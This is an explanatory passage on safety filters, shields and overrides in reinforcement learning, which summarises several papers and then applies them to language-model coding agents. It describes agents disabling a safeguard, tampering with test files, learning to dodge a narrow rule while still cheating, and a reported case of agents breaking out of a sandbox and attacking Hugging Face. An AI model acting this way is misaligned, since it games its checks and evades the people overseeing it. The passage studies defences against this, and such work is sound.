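Recent work on control has mostly accepted the dependence and kept the same safeguard during and after training. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that this need not reduce long-run performance. Their ideal filter replaces an action only if it could lead to a situation from which nobody can rule out a disaster. The agent credits the action it proposed with the reward that follows, even if the filter replaced that action. If the agent learns the best policy for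 this filtered world, the policy and filter together earn as much reward as the best policy that is always safe.

They tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, using five random starting points for each. One filter simulated whether the car could still stop after the proposed action, and no violations occurred during training. Another used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two standard methods that had no filter. With either filter, the car's final performance matched or beat that of both standard methods.

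The theorem assumes that the filter never changes, so it doesn't apply to a greenhouse robot that can unplug the sensor on its own gripper. It also compares the agent only with safe policies, and a policy that disables the filter might get more reward than any of them.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that adding a safety shield after training makes the agent act suboptimally, because it learned without one. The paper's solution is to train the robot using a model of both the environment and the shield instead of retraining it in the real world. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for a competitive game with their safety filters on, so that they learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

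Training without a safeguard doesn't reliably teach an agent to act safely either. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grid world where an agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 each time it slipped into lava. Without a shield, the agent learned to get a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. Shields that limited the risk to 1% or 0.1% prevented nearly all of these accidents.

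*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compares an override with a penalty. Its agents balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a small drone. At each update, the agent chooses a control signal and how long to wait before the next update, and longer waits reduce communication. In the override version, if a prediction shows the machine leaving its safe range, a backup controller takes over and the agent receives a penalty of 100. In the other version, the same prediction triggers only a penalty, whose size adjusts during training.

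| | Override | Penalty only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time between updates | 0.28 to 0.40 seconds | 21% to 52% shorter |
| Violations, best version of each agent | None | Up to 35% |
| Violations on the drone at the end of training | None | 59% |

Haroon and colleagues think the override lets an agent commit to long waits, whereas an agent facing only a penalty has to hedge. Their agents also learned shorter waits when both the override and its penalty were missing from training.

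The advantage disappeared on a more complex drone that moves in three dimensions. The proof behind the backup controller doesn't hold for this drone. At the chosen update rate, the backup is unstable, and some errors would grow by about 19% with each update. The trained agent never triggered the override in tests, even when the drone's mass changed by 30%. But an agent trained with only a penalty had no violations either, and it waited slightly longer between updates.

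### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent that writes software acts mainly through commands and file changes, which another program can read before they take effect. The agent's test suite serves as its sensor, so the equivalent of the gripper rule is that the agent never writes to the test files. The operating system can enforce this rule regardless of the agent's motives.

Enforcing a rule during training still affects what the model learns. If a program that breaks the rule scores 0, the rule works like a penalty. If the trainer discards the program instead, the rule works like screening.

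Group relative policy optimisation reinforces outputs that earn more reward than the group average, so it probably belongs with the methods that take account of interventions. A rule that rejects any program containing the test function's name would teach the model to avoid the name, whether or not the model stopped cheating. Running the tests in a separate process that the model's code can't reach would be better, because it would block tampering with the tests in general rather than one way of doing it.

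That barrier has to hold even if the agent attacks it. None of the simulated cars, drones and spacecraft could attack its safeguard, but language-model agents sometimes can. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had first broken out of an offline sandbox, itself a form of rule enforcement. People can use a log of blocked commands to notice that an agent is looking for a way out. If developers also punish the agent for each blocked command, it may learn to try only commands that the rules fail to block.
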